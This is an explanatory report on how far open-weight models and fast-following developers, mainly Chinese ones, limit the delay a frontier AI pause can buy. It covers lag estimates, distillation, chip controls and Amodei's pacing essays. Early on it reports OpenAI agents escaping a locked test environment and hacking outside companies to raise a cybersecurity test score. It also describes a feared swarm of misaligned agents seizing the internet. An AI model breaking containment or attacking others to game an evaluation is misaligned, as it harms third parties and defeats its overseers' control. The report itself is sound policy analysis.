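# How far open-weight models and fast followers limit what a frontier AI pause can achieve

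## The argument that followers limit what a pause can buy

A frontier AI pause is a halt to building models more capable than today's best. One company could halt alone, a government could halt every developer in its country, or several countries could agree to halt together. Supporters want time to learn how to control such models and to pass laws that address them. A recurring objection in the 2026 debate is that developers who do not pause will build the same dangerous system a few months later, so a pause would achieve only that short delay.

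In this debate, the leader is the developer or country with the most capable models at a given date. In 2026 the leaders are a handful of American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A fast follower is a developer that reaches the leader's level within months, partly by learning from the leader. The Chinese company DeepSeek is a well-known example. It also publishes open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that training produces) are online for anyone to download. Anyone with the hardware can then run or alter these models, and nobody can recall them. Chinese open models made up 41 per cent of 2025 downloads on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to *Fortune* figures cited in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026).

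A model is misaligned when it pursues ends that its developer did not intend. In the standard example of 2026, OpenAI revealed in July that its own agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face. They did it to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a swarm of more capable agents with the same misalignment could have done catastrophic damage. The capability level at which that becomes possible is the danger threshold, and nobody has measured where it lies. Amodei is informed but is only one person, and he worries that within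 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

### Four kinds of restraint

People use "pause" and "slowdown" for at least four different things, and followers matter to each of them in a different way.

The strictest kind of pause halts capability training, so the developer neither starts nor continues any training run meant to produce a more capable model. OpenAI did something like this for a time in 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause model training.

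A developer can also keep training but slow it down, which is called pacing. It usually does this by capping computing power or by limiting how much of the research for the next AI system the current one may do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis from late 2026, treats such limits on inputs and methods as the most representative case of pacing so far.

A company could instead finish the model on schedule but delay its public release for some extra months of safety testing. ChinaTalk does not count this as pacing, because the capability of the company's best model grows as fast as before. *America First*, an essay on coordination between American labs, makes the same observation and finds hope in it, since the labs might slow what reaches the public while keeping their lead in private. The essay calls this speculation. A delayed release still affects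 followers, because they cannot train on the answers of a model they cannot access.

The fourth kind is to restrict internal use. The developer finishes the model but limits what its own staff and agents may do with it, for instance by denying it internet access or keeping it away from AI research. Delaying release doesn't protect against a model that misbehaves inside the company, as when agents taking an internal test attacked Hugging Face. Restricting internal use also slows development of the next model wherever AI does much of the work. Anthropic says Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its code by June 2026.

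The argument about followers is mainly about when the leader crosses the danger threshold. A halt or a slowdown pushes that date back, and keeping the current model out of research does so less directly. Delaying a release does not change it.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument has three premises and two conclusions. Each of them raises a question that evidence can help to settle.

1. A catastrophe can come from whichever developer first deploys a misaligned system above the danger threshold. "Deploys" has to include use inside the company, for the reason just given. The question here is which follower counts: the next most capable developer, or the much larger number of people further back who download open-weight models and modify them.
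2. Followers reach the threshold a fixed lag after the leader would have reached it, whether or not the leader stops. This raises a question of measurement (how far behind are they?) and a harder one about causes. If followers advance partly by copying the leader, how long would a leader that stopped stay ahead?
3. Followers are no more careful than the leader. When they reach the threshold, they deploy. Whether that holds depends on how rivals respond to a pause, and on whether the safety methods that a leader works out in the meantime ever reach them.
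4. Therefore a pause delays the danger by at most the lag. What remains to ask is how much safety a developer can get out of that many months.
5. And a pause may hand the first deployment to someone worse, a claim that needs more than the third premise supplies. A follower who is merely no more careful than the leader is no worse than the leader, so the case for "worse" has to come from evidence about particular followers.

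An example with invented numbers shows how the steps fit together. Suppose the leader would cross the threshold in month 0 and its only follower would cross it in month 6. The leader pauses just before crossing, and the follower continues as before.

| Length of the leader's pause | Leader crosses | Follower crosses | First to cross | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 0 | Month 6 | Leader | None |
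| 3 months | Month 3 | Month 6 | Leader | 3 months |
| 6 months | Month 6 | Month 6 | Both together | 6 months |
| 12 months | Month 12 | Month 6 | Follower | 6 months |
| Permanent | Never | Month 6 | Follower | 6 months |

If the leader pauses for a period $P$ and followers lag by $L$, the pause delays frontier AI by $\min(P, L)$. With a six-month lag, a pause of up to six months causes an equal delay. Pausing for longer adds no further delay and lets followers overtake the leader.

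The table gives the date of the first crossing, which is a catastrophe only if the system that crosses is misaligned. A leader that spends three months making its model safe, and succeeds, can deploy in month 3 without harm. The follower still crosses in month 6 with its own system. The leader's three months of work prevent a catastrophe at that point only if the follower has adopted the leader's methods or the leader's safe model can defend against the follower's unsafe one.

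The same limit applies to pacing. Suppose the leader is twelve months of full-speed work from the threshold and the follower is eighteen. If the leader slows to two-thirds of full speed, it also needs eighteen months, and the two arrive together. In general, a leader with $D$ months of work left and a lead of $L$ months can slow to $D/(D+L)$ of full speed before it loses first place. If it starts slowing two years out instead of one, it can run at 80 per cent of full speed, but the total delay is still at most six months. Each pause also uses up part of the lead, so a leader that has used three months of it on one pause has three left for the next.

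Much of this argument depends on the follower's date staying at month 6. If the follower has been learning from the leader's models, a pause leaves it with less and less to learn from, and its date slips. If the date slips to month 10, a twelve-month pause gains ten months instead of six. ChinaTalk disputes what it describes as a common intuition, that China would continue at more or less the same rate, and concludes that slowing down is more compatible with an American lead than many people think. If that is right, the argument is still valid, but its six-month figure is too low.

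The argument also has to specify who is pausing. A pause by one American company gains time only until its nearest American rival catches up, while a government pause on all American companies lasts until the nearest foreign developer does. If the domestic rival is one month behind and the Chinese follower is six months behind (again invented figures), the company's pause gains one month and the national pause gains six. The most capable developer that is not pausing, sometimes called the second-place developer, sets the limit, and adding participants to a pause changes who that is.

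People at AI companies reason this way about their own position. In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. Axios reported that the signatories acknowledged that no lab could ease off alone under "intense competitive pressure". Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, a follower, reasoned similarly in September 2026. He wrote that if he slacked off or even sabotaged a training run, "other companies' models would develop all the same" (translated in ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*), though he was writing about his career as a programmer, not about catastrophe. If a leader and a follower each treat the other's progress as fixed, both will keep going, even though that assumption is partly wrong in each case.

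### From the 2023 letter to Amodei's pacing essays

The first large public argument over a pause came in 2023, when an open letter on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month halt to the development of more powerful models. Amodei declined to sign, according to Banyan Hill's *This AI Insider Is Sounding the Alarm*, an investment newsletter. The reason he gave in 2026 had little to do with followers. He wrote that the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to any real extent. Studying their alignment was like "trying to study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". By 2026 he thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models, so his remaining objection to slowing down was the one about China.

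Amodei had already put numbers on the China objection. In early 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model, Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk asked him in an interview how he had come to his view on export controls. Amodei cited a standard argument against American AI safety laws, that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down, and called it "absolutely correct". His solution was to widen the lead. "Let's say we're two years ahead," he said, offering the figure as a hypothetical rather than an estimate. The United States could then perhaps use six months of that lead to make sure its systems were safe and still be ahead.

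He proposed using only part of the lead. If the two countries are neck and neck, he said, each has every reason to keep pushing and must also worry that what the other builds is unsafe. A leader that takes this view ends its pause well before the follower catches up. In his example, the pause uses a quarter of the lag. ChinaTalk puts China six to seven months behind in late 2026, and a quarter of that is less than two months.

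In the interview, he also explained why he treats American and Chinese rivals differently. Western companies "can all be brought under the same law", he said, but he saw something close to anarchy between the United States and China. He was sceptical of talks but thought they were worth trying. He said those who wanted a pause should produce evidence of danger strong enough to convince two competing superpowers.

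In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. He said that AI had begun to accelerate the building of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents would do. He proposed three steps. The first was to give outside evaluators employee-like access inside each company, which Anthropic committed to on its own. The second was for companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third was to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

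Followers set the limit in the second step of the argument. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) restates the passage as saying that development within democracies can slow only by the amount of the lead that American companies hold over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If democracies slow by more, those projects could pull ahead. Amodei thinks this would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world" for two reasons. Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. If they got through those risks safely, they would be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

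Amodei therefore proposes lengthening the American lead. In *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) quotes him asking Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wants tougher action against chip smugglers, an end to Chinese developers' remote use of foreign data centres, and stronger security at AI companies so that nobody can steal a model's weights. Kumari reports that he believes such measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years.

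These time spans are hard to reconcile. Amodei hopes that slowing down might gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Under his rule, democracies can slow by no more than their lead, which is about half a year by ChinaTalk's figure. Export controls are supposed to make up the difference over three to five years, but the swarm that worries him could be 6 to 12 months away. Some controls already exist, and controls may start to work before the three to five years are up. Even so, by his numbers, much of the extra time could come after the period when he most wants to use it, unless China agrees to slow down as well.

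He does want to try for agreement. He lists options ranging from narrow bans on certain dangerous uses to a possible limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, with joint testing for acute risks and a global standards body in between. He considers a broad deal to limit the overall rate of development much harder to reach, because the reward for cheating could be enormous. The Chinese government responded mainly to the part about chips. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson warned of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

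Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A country can lead on benchmark scores and trail in factories, robots or drones, and a lead of one model release may not last a month. Bauschard also sees a contradiction, because Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but assumes, when he turns to China, that the same systems will obey whichever state owns them. This charge is only half fair, since Amodei's passage covers both the case where Chinese projects lose control and the case where they keep it. But the two cases call for different evidence. The risk of losing control depends on when anyone crosses the danger threshold and how careful they are. In the case of conquest, the threat is a perfectly aligned Chinese model, and the relevant gap is in military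 capability, which a lead of a few months on a leaderboard may not measure.

Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes AI can be built safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Only the first reason is about followers. He then outlines legislation on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. On China, he wants safety talks and export controls at the same time.

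The second essay appears to treat the lead as less of a constraint. In December 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, summarised its answer to the China objection as being that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei backs three bills to restrain China, which Mowshowitz lists as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

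Mowshowitz agrees with that answer but questions the word "undesirable". Amodei's worry about authoritarian states seems to concern a pause that China does not join, so Mowshowitz asks whether he would want one that included every relevant party. If so, his real objection is the followers, and a treaty or a longer lead could in principle address it. If not, his objection rests on his other two reasons, and Mowshowitz would like him to say so. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, particularly over China's ability to advance the frontier on its own, and that there would be ways to manage China if it were the only worry.

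## How far behind the followers are

Published estimates of how far followers lag behind the leader range from about seven weeks to nine months. Part of that range reflects real differences between followers, since a rival American company is usually closer to the leader than a Chinese developer is. The rest comes from differences in how researchers measure the lag.

Most estimates measure the calendar lag, which is the number of months since the leader first matched the follower's current best score on a capability scale. The scale has to allow comparison between models from different years. The most common one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI computes from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests.

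### How the index and the lag work

Epoch can't simply average the test results, because few models have taken every test and some tests are much harder than others. The pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes the solution, which comes from educational testing. Each model $m$ gets one capability number $C_m$. Each benchmark $b$ gets a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $a_b$, and the model's expected score on the benchmark is

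$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope sets how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch estimates capability, difficulty and slope together, choosing the values that best reproduce models' actual scores. Its capability estimate is about 126 for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 150 for GPT-5, from August 2025.

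Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. The frontier had passed that level on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind the frontier on its release day. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, and then it drops suddenly.

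The gap in points and the gap in months can move in opposite directions. In May 2024 the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 scored 125, only about three points below GPT-4o, the best American model of that month. But Epoch AI counts it as having just caught up with GPT-4, which was then 14 months old. Between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed by more points, 8 on average, but by only four months.

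A given gap in points now represents fewer months because the frontier sped up. GPT-4 stayed on top for almost a year, during which a model one point short of it could be many months behind. Since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, the frontier has gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason step by step before answering. A 7-point gap equals six months at the faster rate and fourteen at the slower one. The debate about pauses measures the gap in months, but the time a follower needs to catch up depends on how fast it gains points, and it may not match the leader's speed.

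### Rival companies, Chinese developers and open-weight models

The best public evidence of how far the nearest closed rival trails the leader is the record of which model ranked first over time. Epoch AI counts 17 models that took first place on the index between February 2024 and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. Before that, GPT-4 held first place for 352 days, which is still by far the longest stretch.

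Seven weeks probably underestimates how long a rival would take to overtake a company that stopped. Epoch counts a change in the lead whenever a new model moves ahead, even if the same company made the model it replaces. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its o1 for the next 98, so OpenAI led for more than six months. Epoch also counts any increase, however small, and says that several of the leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

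GPT-5 led for 61 days, until OpenAI's own GPT-5 Pro passed it. Going by the scores in Epoch's tables, the first model from another company to pass it was Gemini 3 Pro, 103 days after GPT-5 came out. If OpenAI had stopped after GPT-5 and Google had carried on exactly as it did, OpenAI would have kept first place for those 103 days. This is only one case, but 103 days is twice the median.

Chinese developers are further back. Epoch AI puts their average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. It calculates the lag for each day by finding the last date on which the leading American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model, counting scores within one point as equal. The newest models in that analysis date from December 2025, but ChinaTalk gives a similar lag of six to seven months for late 2026.

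A single strong release can make the Chinese lag look smaller. In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for it, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier. On the Artificial Analysis index, it was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. More than half of the weight in that index goes to coding problems and agent tasks, where Kimi K3 is strong.

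scaling01 also asked how long Chinese developers would take to reach the level of Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that Anthropic launched in April 2026. Extending the trends of the two fastest Chinese companies gave about nine months from that launch, and extending the national trend gave eleven. These are forecasts, and the confidence intervals are wide. They come out longer than the calendar lag because Mythos Preview was a large jump in points, and the Chinese trend lines climb more slowly than Anthropic's.

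Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged behind the frontier by about three months on average up to October 2025, and raised that to four months for January to May 2026. The change is well within the margin of error, since the 90 per cent interval on the first estimate ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months.

Epoch estimates that the leading Chinese models are seven months behind and open-weight models only three or four, even though nearly all of the Chinese ones are open-weight. Part of the difference comes from an American model, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B, which briefly matched the best closed model in 2024 and so lowered the average open-weight lag. Epoch's rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up probably matters more. Epoch refits the index on many resampled copies of the data and counts the model as caught up if it outscores the older leader in at least 5 per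 cent of them. Most models that only just pass this test are still behind. When Epoch instead required the open model's own score to be higher, the 2026 lag rose from four months to six.

An eight-point gap at 14 points a year is about seven months, which also fits the six-month figure better than the four-month one. People quote four months, but six is the safer reading of the same data for estimating how long a pause could last.

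### Cybersecurity and other skills

These figures are averages over many skills. Of the individual skills, cybersecurity has the most measurements and is the most relevant to the agent swarm that Amodei fears.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models in mid-2026. Its report *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured for models released from January to September 2025. One set of tests had 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from technically minded novice to expert. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on these as the best closed models of February. In the other set, models had to attack simulated computer networks by themselves from start to finish. One network requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert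 about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on it as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

AISI calls the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. A model may also stall because it lacks one hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan, and the test can't show which. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, agrees that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model on cyber at its release but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

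Others have used different tests. Lyptus Research measures how long hacking tasks would take a human and finds the longest one each model can manage, as The Decoder reports in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a cyber version of the ECI and a test in which models look at photos of half-built IKEA furniture and reason about the assembly. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) compared general ability by matching every leading open model to the first closed model with the same Artificial Analysis score.

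| What the test measures | Open-weight lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb, June 2026 |
| Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| Length of hacking task | 5.7 months | The Decoder, 2026 |
| Cyber version of the ECI | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Long simulated cyberattacks | Almost 7 months | AISI, July 2026 |
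| Spatial reasoning about furniture | About 7 months | Epoch AI, September 2026 |

Lyptus also found that the length of hacking task AI can manage has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Its figure for the lag amounts to one doubling, so open models can handle hacking tasks about half as long as the best closed models can.

### Reports of a nine-month Chinese lag

In November 2026 several outlets reported that Chinese developers were losing ground. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that the lag could reach nine months. It starts from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months for open-weight models and adds two recent obstacles. The United States has tightened its rules on renting foreign data centres to Chinese companies, and American developers have made it harder to train on their models' answers. The nine-month figure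 is a forecast rather than a measurement, and it assumes that the second obstacle slows Chinese developers further.

The article's other evidence doesn't settle the matter. It cites Epoch's lag of six to seven months as a gap in intelligence, but Epoch measured only cybersecurity. It also reports Artificial Analysis scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. That 18-point gap is twice the 9-point gap yaroslavvb found in June between Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.2. But Artificial Analysis has changed its tests since then, and Chinese models did somewhat worse on the new ones, so the two gaps are not on the same scale. The June gap corresponded to a lag of only 3.4 months, and even a true doubling in points would not show how many months the lag had grown.

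Measurements that repeat the same test over time give mixed evidence that the lag is shrinking. AISI's cyber lag narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, and the open-weight lag on the Artificial Analysis index fell from almost 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months in 2026. Epoch's open-weight lag barely changed. All three series end before November, so they would not show a later reversal.

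A lag of nine months would also not be much of a break from the past, since Epoch has recorded lags of 4 to 14 months since 2023. A seven-month lag becomes nine if Chinese developers go two months without a better release, and Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai has postponed releases for lack of chips. Some evaluators had already estimated a lag of close to nine months in the spring. The forum thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* discusses a CAISI evaluation from May 2026. One commenter there points out that an American agency had ranked American models first partly on tests that only it can run.

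### Which way the errors push

Every one of these lags runs from public release dates, and companies use their models before they release them. If the leader holds a model for $h_L$ months before release and the follower holds its own for $h_F$, then

$$\text{true lag} = \text{public lag} + h_L - h_F$$

Release dates understate how far behind followers are when leading companies hold their models longer before release than followers do. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April, although scaling01 warns that it may not have been the final version. If a follower released its model as soon as it was ready, those six weeks would turn a public lag of four months into about five and a half. scaling01 adds that American companies test more thoroughly for safety before release, and suspects that they are holding back their strongest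 models.

Followers also hold models back, which makes public scores overstate how far behind they are. In August 2026 Z.ai at first offered GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The effect can be large between closed rivals. On 17 November 2025 Google's best model on the index was at a level that OpenAI had passed in April, which put Google seven months behind. The next day Google released Gemini 3 Pro and took first place, so the seven-month gap had overstated its lag. Public scores may therefore give a company very little information about what its closest competitor has in-house.

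Measurement problems can also make the lag look too long. Epoch can score a model only after enough benchmark results are public, and DeepSeek's newest flagship still had no score in Epoch's May 2026 table, a month after its release. AISI thinks its own set-up slightly underestimates open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

Benchmark training, by contrast, can make the gap look smaller than it is. A developer can tune a model for well-known public tests, and Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed models on private ones. For that reason, it thinks the true gap is larger than its estimate of four months. Kimi K3 beat American models on many of the benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, but on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Moonshot left out, it scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model.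 A 2025 analysis, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, compared models on unusual machine-learning tasks that they were unlikely to have practised. It found that no open model had matched OpenAI's first o1 model on those tasks eleven months after its release, though it describes its conclusions as tentative. However, AISI found a lag of four months on its short cyber tasks, which is some evidence that the true gap is not very much larger than Epoch's estimate.

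An average score may not track the skills a system would need for a takeover, and this is the hardest error to judge. Z.ai's self-reported results for GLM-5.3 differ widely between two related skills. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* lists 84.5 per cent for GLM-5.3 on a test of finding software flaws, just ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0. Given six hours to develop attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Followers therefore seem to be further behind on long, independent attacks than their average scores suggest.

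But followers are closer in at least one area that matters. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 is level with Claude Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. Better kernels make experiments faster and cheaper, so a follower with that skill can speed up its own research. None of the domain tests above measures how well a model evades monitoring or coordinates with copies of itself, so the gap in those skills could be larger or smaller than estimated.

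## What keeps followers close, and what would slow them

All of these lags describe followers learning from a leader that is still advancing. The objection to pausing assumes that they would keep the same pace if the leader stopped. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the relevant gap is the one that would exist if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and an American part. The American part includes distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training tasks, espionage, returning researchers and help from American models. A pause would leave followers without new American models to copy, but it would not make smuggled chips any less useful.

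ChinaTalk calls learning from the leader "drafting", after the way a cyclist rides behind another to keep the same pace with far less energy. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares China to a water-skier, who may sometimes go faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

### What followers take from the leader

Distillation is the form of drafting with the most public evidence. Language models usually start by learning to imitate text from the internet. A developer who distils sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers instead. The leader has no stronger model to imitate and relies more and more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, such as a hard mathematics problem, and learns from whether the attempt worked. This takes a lot of computing power. American firms now use more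 than half of their computing power for such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. A follower who distils gets many of the resulting skills without doing the trial and error.

In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. But some skills transfer better than others. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists results for models of several sizes that learned from DeepSeek's R1. The smallest scored 83.9 per cent on one mathematics test, compared with R1's 97.3, but only 33.8 per cent on a set of difficult science questions, less than half of R1's 71.5.

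Chinese companies distil on a large scale, if Anthropic's counts are right. In February 2026 Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, about 13 million of them by MiniMax, which focused on coding by agents. In September it reported more than 180 million messages to five Chinese firms over five months. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that one successful campaign can help a whole country, because other Chinese developers can then distil from the first one's model. Distillation also saves followers' scarce chips, since American servers generate the data.

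Followers also copy methods from papers, gossip and people who change jobs. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies built their own within months, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But Epoch AI doubts that copying methods makes up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. American companies can copy Chinese methods too. Even a follower who understood a new method instantly would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

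Training materials also get cheaper with time. Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are simulated tasks with a way to check success, such as a broken program and the tests that a repaired version should pass. Leading companies pay a premium for the newest environments and datasets. ChinaTalk says sellers often offer the same ones to more buyers months later, at much lower prices.

A follower that stole a model's weights would immediately match that model. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal the weights, and says the leading companies are not on track to secure themselves against a state. He counts this risk as a reason for pacing, which would give companies time to improve their security. The estimates below do not include the chance of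 such a theft, because nobody has put a credible probability on it.

### Where Chinese developers get their chips

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. By the end of 2027, American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally, including more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026 that fall just under the export limits. Smugglers bring in others. Federal prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China.

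Renting is the biggest channel for access to restricted chips. American law restricted the sale of chips but not their remote use, so Chinese companies rented time in foreign data centres, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and take it home.

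Enforcement of export controls has had some visible effects. Malaysia began requiring export permits after the United States threatened to restrict shipments there, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. In late 2026 the Commerce Department also tightened the rules on renting computing power. Tom's Hardware reports that the region's data centres now have spare capacity, which is consistent with Chinese customers having lost access. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips, but Huawei can't make up for the lost supply soon. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei's output will equal 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

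Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* doubts that denying chips can preserve a lead. It says the gap shrank from 12–14 months to about two or three while controls grew stricter. Two or three months is well below Epoch AI's average of seven. Even if the gap did shrink that much, followers were getting around the controls at the time by renting compute and distilling models, so the trend is weak evidence of what controls would do with those routes closed.

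### How much drafting is worth

The most explicit estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. According to ChinaTalk, IFP starts from the leading American laboratories' advantage in compute, which is about 16 to 1 even after counting the chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad. IFP infers from how capability has risen with compute in the past that this advantage should give a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates, partly from DeepSeek's experiments with R1, that distillation recovers 6.5 months of that lead. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the measured lag.

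80,000 Hours expresses the same result in chips: distillation helps Chinese developers as much as having four times as many. The two versions agree if every doubling of the compute ratio $R$ adds the same number of months to the lead:

$$\text{lead without distillation} \approx 3.25 \times \log_2 R$$

A ratio of 16 is four doublings, or 13 months. Distillation's fourfold boost is worth two doublings, or 6.5 months.

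Only the lag at the end of this calculation was measured directly. The 13 months come from a model, and the 6.5 months are a judgement based on what ChinaTalk calls scarce evidence. The close match with the measured lag is also a little suspicious, because distillation alone accounts for the whole difference and leaves nothing for copied methods or cheaper data. ChinaTalk therefore thinks total drafting is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months.

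The answer also depends heavily on the compute ratio, and published ratios compare different things.

| Ratio | What it compares | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 to 1 | AI computing power made in each country | 80,000 Hours |
| About 16 to 1 | Top American laboratories and Chinese laboratories, including chips rented abroad | ChinaTalk, reporting IFP |
| About 11 to 1 | Compute available to each country's AI sector if the US tightens its restrictions | A study cited by Anthropic |
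| More than 10 to 1 | Anthropic's spending on compute in 2025 and that of MiniMax and Z.ai combined | Epoch AI |
| About 9 to 1 | The two countries' total AI compute | Parrack |
| About 3.5 to 1 | One leading American laboratory and one Chinese counterpart | Parrack |

80,000 Hours describes the 16 to 1 figure as a comparison between countries, which would directly contradict Parrack's 9 to 1. In the formula above, a ratio of 9 to 1 gives a lead of about 10 months. That is three or four months more than the measured lag, and drafting would have to explain the difference. A ratio of 3.5 to 1 gives just under six months, which is less than the measured lag and leaves nothing for drafting to explain. These estimates are rough, since IFP might have found a different number of months per doubling if it had started from another ratio. But the race to train the next model is between laboratories,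 so the 3.5 to 1 ratio is hard to dismiss.

Other evidence makes it likely that drafting gives followers some benefit. Epoch AI reviewed several cases of one model learning from another and tentatively concluded that distillation can reduce compute needs several-fold. In the most useful case, the open model Olmo 3 beat comparable models while using a sixth as much training data, although distillation was only part of its training method. These savings are in the same range as IFP's fourfold boost. They also fit an estimate by Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft that the gap could almost double without distillation. Several months is therefore a reasonable working estimate of the advantage from drafting, though choosing three months rather than seven would be easy to defend.

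### What Chinese laboratories do by themselves

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that Chinese progress would not stop or slow substantially without access to American models. It grants that distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is an excellent, cheap way to get a new model started on reasoning, but considers it "far from being the primary driver" of Chinese progress. Epoch AI agrees on one point, that a model must learn from its own attempts to reason well across many kinds of task, so followers need large reinforcement learning operations whether they distil or not.

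Kyle Chan made a similar case in written testimony to a House committee on China, pointing to published Chinese innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine. The usual example is DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which makes models cheaper to run. But *The Imitation Trap*, an article in the newsletter AI Under Heaven, observes that even the best Chinese research mostly goes into products that imitate American ones. Chinese equivalents arrive four to six months after an American company launches something new.

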